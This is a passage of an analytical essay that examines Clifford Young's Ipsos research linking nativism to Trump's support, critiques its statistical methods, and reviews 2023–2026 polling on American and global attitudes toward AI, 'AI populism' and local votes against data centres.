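- immigrants take jobs from "real Americans";
- immigrants take social services from "real Americans";
- employers should favour people of this country over immigrants when jobs are scarce;
- America would be stronger if it stopped immigration;
- America would be better off if it let in everyone who wanted to come, where disagreement indicates nativism.

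He then used a poll of 1,006 adults to compare nativism with rival explanations of support for Trump, including authoritarianism, belief in a broken system and a sense of being worse off than one's parents. He mainly used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held constant. Among Republicans, nativism accounted for 56% of the explained impact, authoritarianism for 13% and belief in a broken system for 12%. Among all adults, nativism's share was 67%.

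These percentages make nativism's lead look larger than it was. Judging by the coefficients in Young's appendix, he squared the effects before converting them into shares, so a factor with twice the effect gets four times the share. Before squaring, nativism's effect among Republicans was about 2.2 times that of belief in a broken system (√(56/12)). Young's other method, a network analysis developed at Ipsos, put the two even closer together. With nativism set at 100, belief in a broken system scored 90 among Republicans and 48 among all adults.

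Nativism was the strongest factor in every comparison, but Young's conclusion that Trump's support was "all about nativism" goes further than the results support. Its lead was clear among the public as a whole, but among Republicans, who matter most in a Republican primary, the belief that the system was broken may have counted for nearly as much. That belief probably counted for less among all adults because it was also common on the left. People who held it more strongly were less likely to identify as Republicans, other things being equal.

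The comparison between nativism and authoritarianism was also uneven. Young's four questions about authoritarianism scored 0.537 on a common measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions are related, while his nativism questions scored 0.829. He calls the lower score acceptable, although it is below the 0.6 he gives as a rule of thumb. A less reliable measure usually makes a factor look weaker than it is.

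In *Explaining Trump's Popular Support* (2019), Young, Ziemer and Jackson later tested the nativism index more formally. They found it was related to populism and authoritarianism but distinct from both, and that it predicted support for Trump and for the UK Independence Party. In *Testing the Measurement Invariance of Nativism* (2019), Zhao examined whether a nativism scale means the same thing in different places. People in 19 of 22 countries seemed to understand the questions similarly, but the ranking of countries depended on how Zhao calculated the scores.

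### Did Trump find nativism or create it?

Young said in 2016 that he could not tell whether Trump had found these attitudes or shaped them. Surveys from the previous 20 years showed that nativism among Americans had been flat or falling, depending on the question, while Republicans and Democrats had moved apart. Ipsos's tracker shows a further decline since then. Between 2016 and 2025, the share of Americans who said immigrants take jobs from "real" Americans fell from 43% to 33%, and the share who thought the country would be stronger if it stopped immigration fell from 38% to 33%. Trump won again in 2024 despite this decline, so a rise in nativism cannot explain his success, though the concentration of nativists in one party might.

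The United States also appears more or less nativist depending on the question. Young and Goidel define nativism in terms of who counts as a real American, but most of the five statements are about jobs, services and admitting immigrants. In the 2025 survey, 54% of Americans said being born in the country was important for being "truly" American, while 33% wanted to stop immigration.

Ipsos covers nativism and populism in one populism report, but some scholars would separate them more sharply. Svraka describes populism as a conflict between the people and the elite, and nativism as a conflict between natives and outsiders. Radical-right parties combine them by treating "the people" as the native majority. Much of Young's evidence fits this view. *Populism or a Banana?* reported that people in Mexico, Brazil and Peru tended to believe the system was broken but scored low on nativism. Nativism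 has since grown in Mexico and Peru, where support for stopping immigration rose from about 19% in 2016 to 45% and 49%, respectively, in 2025. Mexico's broken-system index fell by 11 points over the same period. If nativism and populism are separate, Young's 2016 results mean that Trump won the primaries more as a nativist than as a populist.

*Rethinking "Nativism"* (2021) goes further and treats nativism as a racist and xenophobic discourse. That would be a bigger problem for Young's findings. His models included respondents' race but no direct measure of their racial attitudes, so his figure for nativism may include some of the effect of racial resentment. Hooghe and Dassonneville's *Explaining the Trump Vote* (2018), by contrast, considered racist resentment alongside anti-immigrant sentiment.

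Emily Ekins of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that views on immigration set Trump's core primary voters apart, but argued that their motives were unclear and that labels such as nativism were too simple. Young's questions cannot distinguish between these motives, because a worker worried about wages and a voter hostile to foreigners could both agree that employers should hire Americans first, and both would score as more nativist.

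## What Ipsos has found about attitudes to AI, and how Young explains it

Most Americans tell Ipsos that they are worried about AI, but they can have different reasons, such as fear of losing a job or distrust of billionaires. In two 2026 articles, Young and Mendez attribute the pessimism partly to a belief that the economy is rigged. They also predict that job losses would lead to "AI populism", a politics that turns resentment of elites against AI and the companies that build it. Other people at Ipsos did most of the polling.

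### From an occasional topic to a regular one

Ipsos's *Artificial Intelligence*, a dated list of the company's work on the subject, has five items for 2018 and 2019, none for 2020 or 2021, and more than 30 for 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the items are polls and others advertise Ipsos's services. Ipsos lists only one piece about AI from its weekly review of political polling for each year from 2023 to 2026.

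Reuters commissioned several of the larger American polls, including one for which Ipsos interviewed 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023), 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided. Of the people who had backed Trump in 2020, 70% were worried, compared with 60% of those who had backed Biden.

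By August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos were asking about more specific harms. According to the Reuters story that BusinessWorld carried, 71% of 4,446 adults were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", 77% worried that people could use it to stir up political chaos, and 61% were concerned about the electricity it needs. Forty-eight percent said the government should never use AI to choose targets for military strikes, while 24% would allow it.

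In June 2026 Ipsos surveyed 4,531 adults. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reported that 53% worried that they or someone they lived with could lose a job because of AI, and 37% did not. The worry was about equally common among men and women, and across age groups and education levels.

The 71% figure came from a question about the country and the 53% figure from one about the respondent's home, so the drop does not mean that Americans had calmed down. People often expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In another Ipsos poll that June, only 6% of workers thought AI would replace their own job.

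A question that Reuters and Ipsos asked in both 2023 and June 2026 is a better guide to the trend. The share of respondents worried about the increased use of AI rose from 68% to 73%. Each poll has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the margin for the change is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The 5-point rise is therefore probably real, but it is small for three years in which AI went from a novelty to something 40% of Americans use regularly.

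Ipsos' self-funded yearly AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026, has found more positive attitudes than the American polls. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, often in the same people. On average, 54% said that products using AI had changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater effect in the next three to five. People thought the potential benefits outweighed the environmental harm by 49% to 39%. Asians and Latin Americans tended to be positive, while Europeans and North Americans were more often nervous. These attitudes changed sharply between the 2022 and 2023 editions, when ChatGPT appeared, and had changed little since.

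The most detailed recent American results come from a poll Ipsos conducted on its KnowledgePanel for ABC News and The Washington Post. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published on 21 October, reported that 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% good. People under 30 were the most negative, with 65% considering it bad. Respondents were almost evenly split on how AI affected them personally, with 50% saying it was good for them and 49% bad.

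ABC News also reported which dangers people considered a "high risk" as AI grows:

- **Hacking of secure computer systems:** 73%
- **The elimination of many jobs:** 65%
- **People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI:** 62%
- **Greater economic inequality:** 54%
- **Human extinction:** 33%

Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction.

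### Polls that companies and campaigners pay for

Google, which sells AI products, has paid Ipsos for a survey on AI three years running. For the latest, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Ipsos credits the report to Alec Tyson and Annaleise Azevedo Lohr. Two-thirds of respondents had used AI in the previous year, and they split 50–50 on whether AI at work would create jobs and help workers or eliminate jobs and hurt them.

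Ipsos also asked them to choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting industries that AI might affect through regulation. Innovation was chosen by 58% and regulation by 41%. The question presents regulation only as a way to protect industries and leaves out safety, which is a large part of why people want it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll that put the trade-off in terms of safety, found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The samples differ, so wording cannot account for the whole gap, but quoting only one of the two figures could give very different impressions of what the public wants, depending on which was chosen.

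In June 2026 Ipsos polled American workers for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. Two-thirds expected AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. More thought it would mostly benefit owners and executives than thought workers would gain equally. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, largely through the choice of questions. Young and Ziemer's advice to ask which role a pollster is playing applies here too.

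### Young and Mendez's two articles

In the first article, *What Americans agree on about AI*, published on the Ipsos site on 10 April 2026, Young and Mendez wrote that neither party's base had reached a firm view on AI. Republicans and Democrats both supported regulation to protect the economy and public safety, and both preferred restraint to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast. They differed more over regulation on discrimination or the environment.

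That agreement was loose, since voters who want a light touch and voters who want a ban on new models both count as supporters of regulation. In February Ipsos had run a headline about a partisan split over the government's role in regulating AI. In March it reported that only about one person in ten wanted none, but that the parties disagreed about what form regulation should take.

Young and Mendez also noted that, as of April 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment, a big rise in productivity or a major environmental disaster, and had not cured a major disease. By June, Reuters was reporting a wave of AI-related job cuts at large companies, including the software firm Intuit, which was laying off 17% of its staff. The US economy was still adding jobs overall, however.

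The second article, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, uses the 2026 Monitor and seems to date from June. In it, Young and Mendez report that 35% of Americans considered AI's impact on society negative and 10% positive, while a majority called it mixed. Americans were the most likely of all 32 nationalities to expect AI to worsen their country's economy. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited about AI than most.

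The answer choices probably explain much of why the 35% and the 57% in the October poll look like a collapse in AI's reputation. Almost everyone in that poll chose "good" or "bad", whereas most people in the earlier one chose the middle option. If opinion had not moved between the two polls, about 22 points of the middle group would have gone to "bad" and 32 to "good". The people in the middle may therefore lean slightly towards AI, which supports the April article's claim that opinion is still "somewhat up for grabs".

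Young and Mendez describe what the public wants and what politicians might do with it, but Young does not say in either article whether he himself wants the government to regulate AI. Ipsos also lists an interview that Young gave from Mexico in about May or June 2026, on public opinion about AI and how politicians and business leaders can earn the public's trust.

### Does a rigged economy explain the pessimism?

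Young and Mendez write that AI rests on "weak social pillars". Many Americans see it as a danger to their jobs and even to humanity, and they already distrust the system. Young and Mendez argue that AI confirms these Americans' belief that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful, and that the backlash will last until the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.

Other pollsters have also found widespread distrust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In mid-May CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were promoting AI to "give themselves more power", and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, which means many people must think they have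 both good and bad motives.

These results show that distrust and pessimism are both common, but not that one causes the other. People might distrust AI executives because they already fear the technology, or a third factor, such as the news they read, might cause both attitudes. A first step would be to check whether people who call the economy rigged are more negative about AI than others of the same age, income and party. Young used that kind of analysis on nativism in 2016. Interviewing the same people repeatedly could also show which attitude changed first.

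Ipsos's own international data are evidence against this explanation of why Americans stand out. In 2025, the share of Americans who called the economy rigged was close to average, as was the US score on the broken-system index. Thailand and Peru scored highest on the index, yet people in Asia and Latin America tend to be the most positive about AI. If belief in a broken system were enough to make a country pessimistic about AI, Thais should be more pessimistic than Americans. Distrust may still help explain why some Americans dislike AI more than others do, or it may matter only in rich countries where people have more to lose. Young and Mendez would need to add such a condition to their argument.

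Ipsos had produced a different explanation in March 2025, using its Consumer Tracker, a regular survey of Americans. *Why do we worry so much about AI?* tests its author's "pet theory" that the feared harms feel close and personal while the hoped-for benefits feel remote. Ipsos asked Americans how soon various effects would arrive and how much they would matter. Respondents saw loss of privacy and more government surveillance as near and important, and new medical treatments, new jobs and lighter city traffic as further off or less important. Better online search was an exception, since people already noticed that benefit. The author concluded only that the theory held "to some degree".

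One result in the Monitor fits this theory. Only 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with 62% across the 32 countries, so Americans may notice fewer of the immediate benefits. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers University survey, makes the theory less convincing. It found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. If people worried mainly because the benefits seemed distant, daily users should worry less. The theory may also reverse cause and effect, since people who already dislike AI have a reason to call its benefits distant.

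Ipsos found a similar gap between use and trust in *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* (September 2025). Two in three users said they did not trust the tools, yet 73% liked using them for personal tasks. Their trust started to fall over privacy, which suggests a complaint separate from those about a rigged economy and remote benefits.

Some of the unease may have little to do with AI in particular. In March 2026, 66% of Americans told Ipsos that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported almost the same figure, 64%, from an Associated Press poll in October. But in September 2025, 80% had told Ipsos that the world in general was changing too fast. An explanation of American attitudes to AI has to separate them from this wider complaint, and neither the Consumer Tracker's theory nor the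 rigged-economy account does so.

### AI populism and the two parties

In the April article, Young and Mendez expect that if AI starts to have a major effect on the economy and Americans feel left behind, politicians who can direct populist feeling against AI will have an opening. They argue that job losses caused by a handful of large companies would add to the existing dislike of elites, and that some populist lawmakers in both parties have already taken up the cause. The argument closely follows Young's three-condition model, with job losses as the opportunity, anger at the system as the public appeal and those lawmakers as the entrepreneurs. Young and Mendez do not say how many jobs would have to be lost, so it will be hard to tell when the prediction has failed.

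They also suggest that AI might unite Americans across party lines. Polls by Ipsos and Rutgers give mixed evidence on that.

| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, late 2024: confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% | 45% |
| Rutgers, summer 2026: the same | 44% | 56% |
| Rutgers, summer 2026: want AI strictly regulated | 62% | 57% |
| Reuters, June 2026: fear a job loss in the household | 61% | 47% |
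| ABC News, October 2026: AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| ABC News, October 2026: high risk of greater inequality | 66% | 36% |

Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, Republicans overtook Democrats in confidence in AI, while overall public confidence stayed at about 46%. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 through an online panel that was not a random sample, but Ipsos's polls for news organisations show a similar shift. In May 2023, Trump's voters were more likely than Biden's to see AI as a danger to humanity. In October 2026, when asked a different question, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

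The timing suggests that people judge AI partly by who is in power. Trump replaced Biden between the two Rutgers surveys, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Young and Mendez had reported that belief in a broken system also shifted from one party to the other after the 2024 election. Distrust of the system and distrust of AI therefore seem to have moved together within each party, which gives their explanation some support that it lacks in the comparison between countries. This pattern also makes a shared revolt less likely, since one party's voters may calm down just as the other's become angry.

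Support for strict regulation has held up better, with majorities in both parties. But this support is weak evidence of AI populism, because people can want rules without resenting anyone. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little to regulate it, and so did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

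The October poll shows more clearly which complaints the parties share. Majorities of both saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that it would increase inequality. Worry about inequality differed by party but was similar at every income level. A campaign about lost jobs could therefore appeal to both parties now, while one about the rich getting richer would mostly reach Democrats and independents. Young and Mendez expect worries about jobs and inequality to merge once large companies start cutting jobs.

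### The data-centre votes

The first big electoral backlash against AI was over data centres, which house its computers. On 3 November 2026 Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

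Ipsos had found similar worries beforehand. In September, 69% of Americans were concerned about AI data centres, including 80% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Their top concerns were strain on water and energy supplies. In May, only 27% had agreed that such centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 44% opposed building new ones, compared with about two-thirds in the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. Some of that rise may be real, as data centres became an issue in several major election campaigns, but the two polls cannot show how much because their wording differed.

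Young and Mendez's prediction does not fit these votes well. They expected job losses to come first and listed the environmental impact of AI among the issues likely to divide the parties. Instead, voters in many places turned against data centres while national employment was holding up, and most Republicans shared the concern even though about half of them considered AI good for society. ABC News found that people objected more to data centres in their own communities than to new ones elsewhere in the country. Worry about the local water supply, unlike general anger at technology companies, would produce that difference.

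A politician could still make the issue a populist one by telling voters that they are paying higher electricity bills so that a few rich companies can grow. The ballot results do not show how many voters already saw it that way. To find out, Ipsos could ask opponents of data centres whether they would accept one that paid for its own power and water. Those who still said no would be more likely to be drawn to AI populism than those who said yes, who would mainly have been objecting to the costs.
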